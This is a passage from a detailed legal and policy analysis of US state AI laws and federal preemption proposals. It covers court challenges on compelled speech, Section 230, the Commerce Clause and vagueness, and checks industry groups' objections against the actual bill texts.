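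A president cannot cancel a state law by order. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard could override state laws unless Congress clearly gave the agency that power. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. In March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, welcomed the framework but warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge".

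On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research group, and Trahan joined him after Anthropic announced the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model. The draft would have made the main duties of the three frontier laws federal. It would have preempted AB 2013 and part of California's watermarking law, and barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States would have kept their laws on how people and companies use AI. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of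 advanced AI.

### The FRONTIER Act and the move to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets, so "new" does not appear to exempt laws already in force. States would keep their general laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, and laws protecting children.

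The bill would therefore override state law in the area where the states already agree most. It would do nothing about deepfake laws, chatbot rules or Colorado's new statute on automated decisions, which vary more and affect many more companies.

The bill would also give developers a stricter rule than most states have. Large developers would face yearly audits, and the very largest would have to retain a licensed outside organization to assess their safety continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that preemption tends to pass when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. CCIA was not among the nine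 organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill. Its absence suggests that uniformity alone was not enough to win an enthusiastic endorsement, though it does not prove that CCIA opposed the bill.

The bill's definitions show how a federal law could add to the patchwork if it did not replace the state laws. The states identify large developers by revenue alone. The federal bill counts a company as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Among companies that have trained a frontier model, one with $600 million in revenue and $500 million in AI spending would be large only under the state laws, while one with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be large only under the federal bill.

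This became a practical question on November 19, when Trahan released a summary of an updated version with "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive. Under a floor, a 72-hour federal deadline for reporting incidents would presumably replace California's 15-day one, but a state could still demand a report within 24 hours or a more rigorous audit. Alvarez had recommended a floor, citing the Clean Air Act. CCIA has rejected one because states would keep adding requirements. Both describe the effect of a floor correctly. History suggests that an industry can manage some variation. After 1967, carmakers faced a federal emissions standard and a stricter one in California, and they learned to manage two standards but not more.

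The bill has not become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan promised in a November release to publish the full text of her update, but she had not done so by November 29. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to start again, in a House with a Democratic majority.

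The patchwork argument is partly right. States regulate AI differently, and companies pay to track the laws and to report the same event to several agencies. The burden could grow if states add to the shared template or pass more laws like AB 2013 that apply to small developers. But the bill counts greatly exaggerate the burden, and a large developer can follow all three frontier laws with one compliance program. No real example supports the stronger claim that the laws make contradictory demands.

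## Do the constitutional objections hold up in court?

Congress has not overridden the states' AI laws, so a company that wants one struck down has to persuade a judge. The main rulings so far concern three California laws and one lawsuit over a chatbot. They all come from trial courts, whose decisions other judges need not follow. Satirists, online platforms and Elon Musk's xAI, which NetChoice counts as a member, challenged the California laws. No trade association was a plaintiff in any of the cases, but NetChoice supported some of the challengers with amicus briefs.

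| Case | Claim | Court | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, on a chatbot and a teenager's suicide | A chatbot's output is speech (raised as a defense) | Middle District of Florida | Motion to dismiss, May 2025 | Judge let the lawsuit proceed; the parties settled in January 2026 |
| *Kohls v. Bonta*, on California AB 2655 (platforms and election deepfakes) | Section 230; First Amendment | Eastern District of California | Summary judgment, August 2025; on appeal | Judge struck down the whole law under Section 230 |
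| *Kohls v. Bonta*, on California AB 2839 (people who share election deepfakes) | First Amendment; vagueness | Eastern District of California | Summary judgment, August 2025 | Judge blocked the law permanently |
| *X.AI v. Bonta*, on California AB 2013 (training data summaries) | Compelled speech; vagueness | Central District of California | Preliminary injunction, March 2026; on appeal | Judge refused to block the law |
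| *X.AI v. Weiser*, on Colorado SB 24-205 (automated decisions) | First Amendment; interstate commerce; due process; equal protection | District of Colorado | Enforcement paused, April 2026 | No ruling on the claims before the legislature replaced the law |

A preliminary injunction blocks a law while the case goes on. To get one, a challenger must show, among other things, that it will probably win. A judge can refuse one without finding the law constitutional. Summary judgment decides the claim in the trial court. A motion to dismiss comes at the start of the case, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

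### Required reports, disclosures and warnings

How far the First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak depends on which test the judge applies.

A law that treats speech differently because of its topic or viewpoint faces strict scrutiny. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest, and few laws survive. Commercial speech gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court decision, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The easiest test for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985), which lets it require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

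The lawsuit over California's AB 2013 is the first important test of these rules on AI developers. The law requires a summary of a model's training data covering twelve topics, such as where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected it. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, days before the law took effect.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data disclosure law in March 2026, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He treated the training data summaries it requires as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. xAI argued that the state's real aim was to influence the output of xAI's models, and quoted language about biased data. Bernal answered that the quotation came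 from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from the bill or any legislator. He then applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

California won narrowly. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he left open whether further evidence would show they have little value. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

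xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). No ruling appears to have followed by early December. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad decision for xAI could undo other disclosure laws too. Lawfare discusses AB 2013 alongside SB 53 and a House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set similar rules for the whole country.

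SB 53 is harder to classify than AB 2013 because a safety framework contains a developer's judgments about which dangers are serious and how well it can control them, while AB 2013 requires a factual list of data sources. Those judgments are meant more for the public and the state than for customers comparing products. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. It thought the reports went beyond commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. A challenger to SB 53 would rely on that case. California could reply that developers write their own frameworks, that the largest developers published such documents before the law required it, and that preventing mass casualties is a much stronger interest than informing shoppers.

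State-designed labels have done worse in court. California's AB 2839 exempted satirical deepfakes only if they carried a disclaimer in a format the law set. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez found that the law probably compelled speech unconstitutionally.

The compelled-speech objection has partly held up in court. It has worked against a state's labeling requirement for political satire, but has so far failed against a requirement that AI developers publish facts about their products.

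### Limits on what a model may produce

A rule on what a model may say or how its developer builds it raises a First Amendment problem only if it restricts someone's speech. One federal judge has directly considered that question for a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, which she attributed to his conversations with the company's chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit.

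Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", WUFT (2025) reported. But she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticizes her analysis as cursory. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no appeals court will review her analysis.

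The part of Conway's ruling about users may matter more than the part about the chatbot. If a listener's right to receive information is enough, the associations do not need to prove that a machine speaks or that its developer speaks through it. CCIA made a similar argument against AB 1064, telling Governor Newsom that teenagers have a right to receive information. Conway did not decide how strong that right is, or whether a child's safety outweighs it.

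The deepfake cases were simpler, because a person makes the video and chooses to share it. AB 2839 banned "materially deceptive" election content likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, and anyone who received such content could sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny because the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. The law also let candidates post labeled deepfakes of themselves.

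The judge agreed that California had a compelling interest, citing the 2024 robocalls that faked President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay home. The law failed because the state had not tried narrower measures. It could have banned only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or let only injured candidates sue. Defamation, privacy and copyright law also already gave people who were harmed a remedy. Under strict scrutiny, the associations' argument that existing law is enough therefore becomes a legal reason to strike a law down, though it has much less force under the easier tests.

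xAI's Colorado suit would have shown whether a rule against discrimination can count as a rule about speech. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), the company claimed that SB 24-205 would force it to change the training, instructions and outputs of Grok, its chatbot. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Then the company, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the schedule, since legislators might rewrite the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge agreed and protected companies from penalties in the meantime.

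This was a practical victory for xAI, because the law never took effect as written, but not a victory for the constitutional claim. The suit may have added to the pressure on legislators, though EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the law was already a prime target for the Trump administration.

The objection to limits on output has partly held up in court. Mendez accepted it in a challenge to a law that punished people for sharing political fakes. No judge in these cases has used it to block a rule on how a chatbot behaves or how a developer trains a model.

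### Section 230

The associations often cite Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, alongside the First Amendment because it can also defeat state laws. It shields websites from most liability for what their users post. California's AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove certain political deepfakes that users reported near an election. Mendez ruled from the bench in August 2025 that "the entire statute is preempted", according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The court therefore did not need to decide the First Amendment claim.

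California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, so the ruling may be overturned. X, Rumble, the Babylon Bee and others have asked that court to keep the law blocked, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

The Section 230 argument is unlikely to apply far beyond laws of this type. Section 230 protects a company from responsibility for information that somebody else provides. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to that protection because its own system writes the answer, though the question could be closer when a chatbot repeats a web page. The frontier laws do not regulate what users post.

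The Section 230 objection is therefore *partly borne out*. It defeated one law about AI-generated content on social media, but it does not obviously apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have read the clause as also limiting what states can do, even where Congress has not acted. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may almost never favor its own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can still strike down a law that treats them alike if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

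The associations' complaint that a few states are setting rules for the whole country fits this doctrine well, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so producers argued that they would have to change their farms nationwide. The Court held that large effects in other states do not by themselves make a state law invalid. It also rejected the claim that the law's burden outweighed its benefits, but the justices disagreed about why, and most of them would still allow some form of that balancing test.

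An AI developer would have a harder case to make than the pork producers did. The frontier laws do not favor local companies, and California's falls heavily on its own developers. Under the balancing test, the developer would need evidence of a heavy burden, which the associations have not produced for the frontier laws. A developer can also comply with all three laws through one program. A small company facing many different chatbot or hiring laws might have a better claim.

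Parties that could argue in court that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce have put little weight on that claim. NetChoice's letter to Connecticut noted that President Trump's executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws on those grounds. When the department intervened in Colorado, it made an equal protection claim, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). NetChoice's account of the same complaint adds the First Amendment, but neither account mentions interstate commerce. xAI did include the claim, as National Law Review reports. In the Ninth Circuit case over California's design rules for children's websites, NetChoice (2026) offered several alternative grounds for ruling in its favor, with eight pages on the First Amendment and about one on the Commerce Clause.

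None of these courts has yet ruled on the commerce objection to an AI law, but the pork decision makes it the least promising of the constitutional arguments.

### NetChoice's record on social media

NetChoice's website lists 27 cases against states and cities. In a letter to Connecticut's governor, it said it had won permanent injunctions in three of those states. Its record is more mixed than the letter suggested, and the California case over SB 976 shows where it wins and loses.

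SB 976 bars companies from showing children feeds built from their personal data without a parent's consent. NetChoice challenged the whole law. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the law's limits on notifications and access at certain hours, and its requirement to publish information. He left the feed rules in place.

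The Ninth Circuit agreed about the feeds in September 2025, for two reasons. NetChoice could not argue on behalf of individual members, because each company's algorithm works differently and the court would need to hear from the company itself. NetChoice also failed to show that the rules were unconstitutional in enough of their applications to strike them down for everyone. Its letter to Connecticut argued that similar feed rules violated the First Amendment, but mentioned only the first reason.

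Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately. On August 5, 2026, Davila denied them preliminary injunctions in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He divided a feed's work into two steps. First, a platform removes or demotes posts that break its written standards. The Supreme Court treated that kind of choice as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice*, and SB 976 does not regulate it. The platform's software then ranks the remaining posts by predicting, from a user's past behavior, which ones that user will like, comment on or watch to the end.

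Davila held that the platforms had not shown that this ranking expresses anything, calling it "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies argued that their engineers choose the software's goals, but he thought that choosing to maximize engagement did not express a message either. *Moody* had left this question open, so an appeals court could still disagree.

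A chatbot combines the two steps that Davila separated. It predicts text, which resembles ranking, and its developer trains it to refuse some requests and follow written principles, which resembles a platform's content standards. On this reasoning, a state that ordered a developer to change its chatbot's stance on a moral question would face a serious First Amendment claim, but a rule against designs that keep children talking longer would be easier to defend. Davila's case did not involve chatbots, and a judge could find even text prediction more expressive than ranking because it produces new sentences instead of sorting existing videos.

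The ruling about members could also limit challenges to AI laws, because models differ at least as much as feeds do. An association may have to challenge an AI law as a whole, while only developers could challenge how it applies to them. That would make it harder for a company to leave the lawsuit to its trade group.

NetChoice's objection to warnings probably carries over best to AI. On November 13, 2026, it sued New York over a law requiring warnings about social media's effects on mental health (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It argues that the law makes companies "speak the state's preferred message", and a court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). NetChoice also argues that the warnings block speech that users are entitled to see (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media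 warning label*).

NetChoice's letter on Connecticut's SB 5 bases its objection to required warnings on two rulings. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court treated most compelled notices as presumptively unconstitutional, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have covered 20% of an advertisement for sugary drinks. NetChoice also says that scientists still dispute whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, so the warning is not an uncontroversial fact. The same reasoning could defeat a required warning that chatbots are bad for children. It would be weaker against a notice that the user is talking to a machine, because that notice is short and undeniably true.

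The constitutional case against age checks is less certain than NetChoice implied in its letter telling Connecticut that federal courts have consistently found fault with them. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. That decision concerned material that is obscene for minors, so it does not settle whether a state can require age checks for a homework chatbot.

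### No challenge to the frontier laws

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. It is less certain whether anyone has sued over Illinois's law, because NetChoice's list includes a case called *NetChoice v. Illinois*, and it is unclear from the name which law the case challenges.

The lack of a lawsuit against SB 53 is informative because the law took effect in January 2026, at the same time as AB 2013. xAI sued over AB 2013's training data summaries and later over Colorado's law, so it was willing to sue a state. It may have judged SB 53 less burdensome, since a training data summary could reveal trade secrets, while a company chooses what to put in its safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic, the other obvious plaintiffs, say they support the frontier laws.

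The associations' letters point the same way, since none of the three on SB 1047 and SB 315 made a free-speech argument.

The constitutional objection to the frontier laws can't be tested yet, and the industry has so far shown little interest in testing it. That doesn't prove the laws are constitutional. Developers may be waiting for the Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013, or for Congress to override the states. They may also not want to be known for suing over a safety law. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, and plaintiffs often wait until a deadline is close.

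### Amicus briefs on both sides

In the California deepfake litigation, NetChoice argued in a trial court brief that forcing websites to label or remove political posts violated the First Amendment and Section 230. Judge Mendez relied on Section 230, but the plaintiffs had also raised it, so the brief may have made no difference. In a brief on appeal, NetChoice added that platforms would struggle to tell malicious deepfakes from satire and would take down too much.

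CCIA and SIIA filed a joint brief on September 15, 2026, supporting Meta, TikTok and Google in their appeal over SB 976. Google lists both associations among the groups it funds, so the brief is partly a second submission from the same side, though that doesn't make its legal argument wrong.

An opposing brief shows the clearest signs of having influenced the court. In his August order, Davila twice quoted a brief from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and a group of law and technology scholars, which described the companies' ranking choices as "designed to evaluate users, not messages". He adopted much the same distinction. He may only have been borrowing a good phrase for a conclusion he had already reached, since he had doubted in 2024 that such feeds were expressive.

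Free-speech groups do not side with the industry. On July 22, 2026, Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief supporting California in the AB 2013 appeal. The brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that transparency laws can end companies' control over information about their systems and help people make decisions as consumers and citizens. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), which also supports California, argues that xAI has already complied with the law without apparent harm and has not named any concrete burden. These briefs weaken the suggestion that opposing AI disclosure laws is simply the pro-speech position.

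### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

In July 2026 the First Amendment argument was also raised against a federal proposal. President Trump's December 2025 order had told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The agency went further in its draft policy statement, saying that a company may be deceiving its customers if it presents a model as accurate but steers it toward other goals without telling them. The company could fix this by changing the model or displaying a prominent disclaimer.

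NetChoice (2026) supported the draft's aim but criticized its method. It cited *Moody* for the principle that companies' choices about how to filter and refine outputs are protected, and warned that a regulator judging a developer's "ideological objectives" would be policing those choices. Its practical objection was that the draft excused accidental errors but might treat a model's deliberate refusal to explain how to make a weapon as suppressing accuracy. NetChoice asked for an exemption for good-faith safety measures and for companies obeying a state law.

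The civil-liberties organizations Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted the agency to withdraw the statement altogether. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), they argued that no neutral version of a language model exists. After initial training, developers have to teach a model how to behave, using people's preferences about which answers are better, and the result always reflects somebody's values. In the organizations' view, an official who declares one version accurate is choosing a viewpoint. They compared the proposal to an agency telling a newspaper to change its editorial policy or print a disclaimer.

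The groups' account of training is the best argument against extending Davila's reasoning to chatbots. He thought that human choices in building a system do not make its output expressive, but the groups think those choices do make it expressive, and they cite earlier rulings that protected search results and video games. The Supreme Court has not decided which view applies to AI.

The civil-liberties groups agreed with NetChoice that a policy statement cannot override state law. NetChoice has more at stake because it wants preemption. It criticized a proposal from an administration it supports, which is some evidence that its free-speech argument is more than a tactic against state regulation, though its members would also have had to carry the disclaimers.

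Two of the associations' arguments are in tension. NetChoice praised the FTC for confirming that existing consumer protection law covers AI, then asked the agency not to apply that law to much of what models produce. Character Technologies similarly raised a First Amendment defense in an ordinary lawsuit over a death. If courts protect more of what models produce, legislatures can rely less on existing law to deal with the harm it causes.

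## Are the bills vague, and do the filings describe them correctly?

xAI also argued that AB 2013 was too unclear to obey. Judge Bernal held that the law was probably not vague, The Volokh Conspiracy reports, and his appears to be the only ruling on that question for a law written specifically about AI. The associations make the claim mostly in letters, where no opposing lawyer has to answer it. Anyone can check it, though, by reading the letter beside the bill as it stood on the day the association wrote.

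### What counts as vague in law

Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a vague law is void. This rule protects people from punishment without fair warning and stops officials from inventing a law's meaning as they enforce it. Judges apply the rule most strictly to criminal laws and laws that affect speech. They are more lenient about business regulation, since a company can consult a lawyer or ask the regulator. Which standard applies to a chatbot law may therefore depend on whether a chatbot's output is speech, which courts have not settled.

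Lawmakers do not have to be perfectly precise. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court did not expect "mathematical certainty" even from a law that restricted protest. Open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" survive vagueness challenges because courts have long applied them.

People who call a bill vague usually mean that a term is broad, which is a different fault. A law that banned every chatbot for everyone under 18 would be very broad but clear. Stout (2025), writing for a research group in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, warned that a wide definition of AI could impose unsuitable rules on ordinary software, but added that a narrow one could miss new products. Lawmakers have to choose between those risks, and a court will not strike down a business regulation merely because they chose the wide definition.

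A law is overbroad under the First Amendment when it restricts far more speech than it legitimately can. This rule is separate from the one against vagueness, and the coalition letter on AB 1064 invoked both against the same definitions.

### The rulings on online safety laws

Courts have found parts of at least three state laws on children's use of the internet too vague. In 2025, a federal judge in Arkansas struck down Act 689, which required social media companies to check users' ages and get parents' permission for minors. He ruled that it was vague and violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Social Media Verification Law Struck Down by Judge* (2025).

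CCIA and NetChoice won a similar ruling against Texas in August 2024. HB 18 required platforms to keep known minors away from content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" harms such as suicide, substance abuse and bullying. The trial judge found that requirement vague but held that the law defined the companies it covered clearly enough. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit kept the requirement blocked because it conflicted with Section 230 (*Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Douglas, 2026). The court expressly left the constitutional questions undecided, so no appeals court has ruled on the vagueness finding.

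The Ninth Circuit issued the most useful decision for the associations in March 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), which concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law on how online services treat children. The terms that failed the vagueness challenge were "materially detrimental", "best interests" and "well-being" (Marmor, 2026). They appeared in limits on the use of children's data and in a ban on "dark patterns", which are designs that steer users into choices. In *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, Marmor notes that other states use the same terms in their own laws.

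NetChoice won only in part. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the judges lifted the block on the rule requiring companies to estimate users' ages. The case is still at a preliminary stage, so the court has held only that the terms are likely too vague.

The California law required a company to predict how a design would affect a child it did not know. A chatbot law that used "well-being" the same way would be vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. The frontier laws are less vulnerable because they use computing operations and revenue to define who is covered, and they define a catastrophe largely by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage.

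The company xAI raised the same objection to Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 24-205. It complained that the law did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. The law defined the first two terms at some length but did not define the third. The legislature replaced the law before any judge could rule.

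### Checking the terms that the associations called vague

Three filings show how well the complaint of vagueness fits the text: the letter that CCIA and four other groups sent Governor Newsom about AB 1064 in September 2025; CCIA's *A 3411* (2026), which requests a veto of the New York bill of that number; and NetChoice's October 2025 comment to the White House on the Biden-era voluntary commitments.

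| Term | Did the text define it? | Was there real doubt? | Did later text fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Companion chatbot" (AB 1064) | Yes, with three exemptions | Some, about general-purpose chatbots | No; a 2026 proposal used a looser definition |
| "Emotion-based" (AB 1064) | No | Yes | The 2026 definition did without it |
| "Consistently" and "inappropriate" (A 3411) | No | Yes, in an early draft | Yes, 14 months before CCIA's letter |
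| "Conspicuously" (A 3411) | No | A little | No |
| "Inaccurate" (A 3411) | No | No, because companies did not have to apply it | No need |
| "Instance" (A 3411) | No | Yes | No |
| "Societal risks" (voluntary commitments) | No, but with two examples | Yes, though no penalty depended on it | No need |

The coalition's complaint about "emotion-based" questions in AB 1064 was fair. The bill as passed, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), never defined the phrase. The coalition's better example was a chatbot that prompts a child to keep a journal about their mental state. A parent might welcome such a product, but its developer could not be sure whether the definition covered it.

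The coalition understated how much the rest of the definition limited the bill's reach. A chatbot counted as a companion only if it simulated "a sustained humanlike relationship" by doing all three things the bill listed, so asking one friendly question was not enough. The bill also exempted systems that a business used solely for customer service or designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The coalition acknowledged the customer service exemption but still cited a tech support chatbot as evidence that the bill was too broad.

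The coalition also wrote that the definition would cover many chatbots lawmakers probably did not mean to include. But the bill's findings state that companion features "regularly appear" in products not intended to meet social needs, and that this increases the risk to young users. Lawmakers apparently meant to cover general-purpose chatbots that behave like companions. The coalition had good reason to oppose that choice, which could affect its members' main products, but its objection was to the definition's breadth rather than its vagueness.

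The bill did contain a vaguer phrase that the coalition did not quote. It would have barred operators from offering children a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of putting validation of a user's beliefs or desires above "factual accuracy or the child's safety". An operator would have had to decide whether a chatbot broke that rule by encouraging a 12-year-old who expects to become a famous singer, and each violation would have carried a penalty of $25,000. The phrase resembles the terms that the Ninth Circuit later found too vague.

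After Newsom vetoed the bill, a proposed ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), defined a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet "a user's social needs". This definition avoids the word "emotion-based", but it is probably broader, because nearly any modern chatbot can meet some social need.

New York's A 3411 would have required generative AI systems to carry a notice that their output may be inaccurate. In August 2026 CCIA told Governor Kathy Hochul that the bill left four key terms undefined ("conspicuously", "consistently", "inaccurate" and "inappropriate"), but two of those words were no longer in it.

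CCIA was quoting an earlier draft, the A print of the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). That draft required a warning "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" that outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". The final version, the B print, requires only a clear and conspicuous notice that outputs "may be inaccurate". The B print dates from June 9, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *A 3411* (2025), and the legislature passed the bill nine months later. Plural Policy's summary still includes "consistently apprise", so CCIA may have taken that term from an outdated summary, but the summary does not include "inappropriate".

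The mistake also undermines CCIA's argument that an audio product might have to give a spoken warning before every response. That argument relied on the word "consistently", and without that word, a single notice could plausibly be enough. CCIA was still right that the bill didn't explain how a product without a screen should "display" a notice.

The word "inaccurate" did not need a definition either, because the company would only have had to print the sentence, not judge whether any answer was accurate.

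The other two complaints hold up. Three privacy lawyers who compared the drafts point out that New York's earlier law on algorithmic pricing defined a clear and conspicuous disclosure (LexBlog, 2026). For example, the disclosure had to be in the same medium as the price and in wording an average consumer could easily see and understand. Legislators could have copied that definition.

The unclear penalty mattered more. The bill set a fine of up to $1,000 per violation and counted each user who did not get the notice as "a separate violation for each instance". CCIA was right to ask whether that meant one violation per user or one per conversation. If violations were counted per user, a company that failed to show 100,000 users the notice would risk a $100 million fine. The maximum could be many times higher if they were counted per conversation.

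Hochul vetoed the bill in November. Its Assembly sponsor, Clyde Vanel, said he thought he had worked out language with the industry that was "flexible enough to accommodate different types of platforms" (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). So some of the wording that CCIA called vague was deliberately flexible. A precise rule for where the notice goes would have been easier to follow but would have suited voice assistants and image generators less well.

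NetChoice objected to the voluntary commitments because they asked companies to address "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". Hedger wrote that "what constitutes a societal risk is impossibly vague". (Axios reported this as a complaint about what counts as bias, but NetChoice was objecting to the wider term, "societal risk".) The phrase is loose, and the two examples do not show what else it covers. But the commitments were promises, and a company that misread one faced no fine, so the constitutional rule against vague laws does not apply.

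Hedger anticipated part of this answer. He argued that the promises were never really voluntary, because the Biden administration had leverage over the companies. He also thought that leaving the commitments in place would encourage states to copy them. If a legislature copied "societal risks" into a statute with penalties, the objection would become much stronger.

He had a better point about how long the commitments last. They were to remain in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" took effect, but they didn't specify whether those regulations had to be federal. A developer could reasonably wonder whether SB 53 had already ended its promises on some of these issues.

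The vagueness argument is partly right. Courts have found vagueness in laws on children's online safety, and AB 1064 and A 3411 each left at least one important point unclear. But most of the terms in the table were defined, harmless or no longer in the bill, and the only court to consider whether an AI law was vague found the law clear enough.

### Leftover objections in the AB 1064 letter

The AB 1064 letter also describes parts of the bill incorrectly. CCIA and its co-signers wrote that the bill would not let a "developer" make a companion chatbot available to a child, including 16- and 17-year-olds. The bill put the duty on an "operator", and the sentence they quoted continues with an "unless" clause. That clause would have allowed a company to offer a chatbot that was not foreseeably capable of six listed behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges.

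The coalition's letter to the governor left out the condition, and so described a conditional rule as a ban. The coalition could have argued, as NetChoice did, that no chatbot would ever meet the condition, because any language model might produce something harmful if a determined teenager kept trying. That is a strong objection.

The coalition also claimed that companies would be liable because a child could foreseeably lie about their age. Before 2027, the bill would have treated a user as a child only if the operator actually knew they were one. From 2027, it would have treated a user as a child unless the operator had "reasonably determined" that they were an adult. These rules would not have made a company liable for every successful lie, but they would probably have led to more age checks, which was the coalition's privacy concern.

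Some of these errors may come from objections written for an earlier draft of the bill. On September 5, two weeks before the letter, the Senate narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and removed the wider category of "covered products", according to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). A later legislative analysis, *Governor's Veto* (2025), says these amendments removed several provisions that opponents had objected to. The coalition thanked lawmakers for the changes but seems not to have updated all of its objections.

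### What SB 1047 would have required

Lawmakers substantially rewrote SB 1047 in August 2024, before Chamber of Progress's coalition and then SIIA and CTA asked Newsom to veto it.

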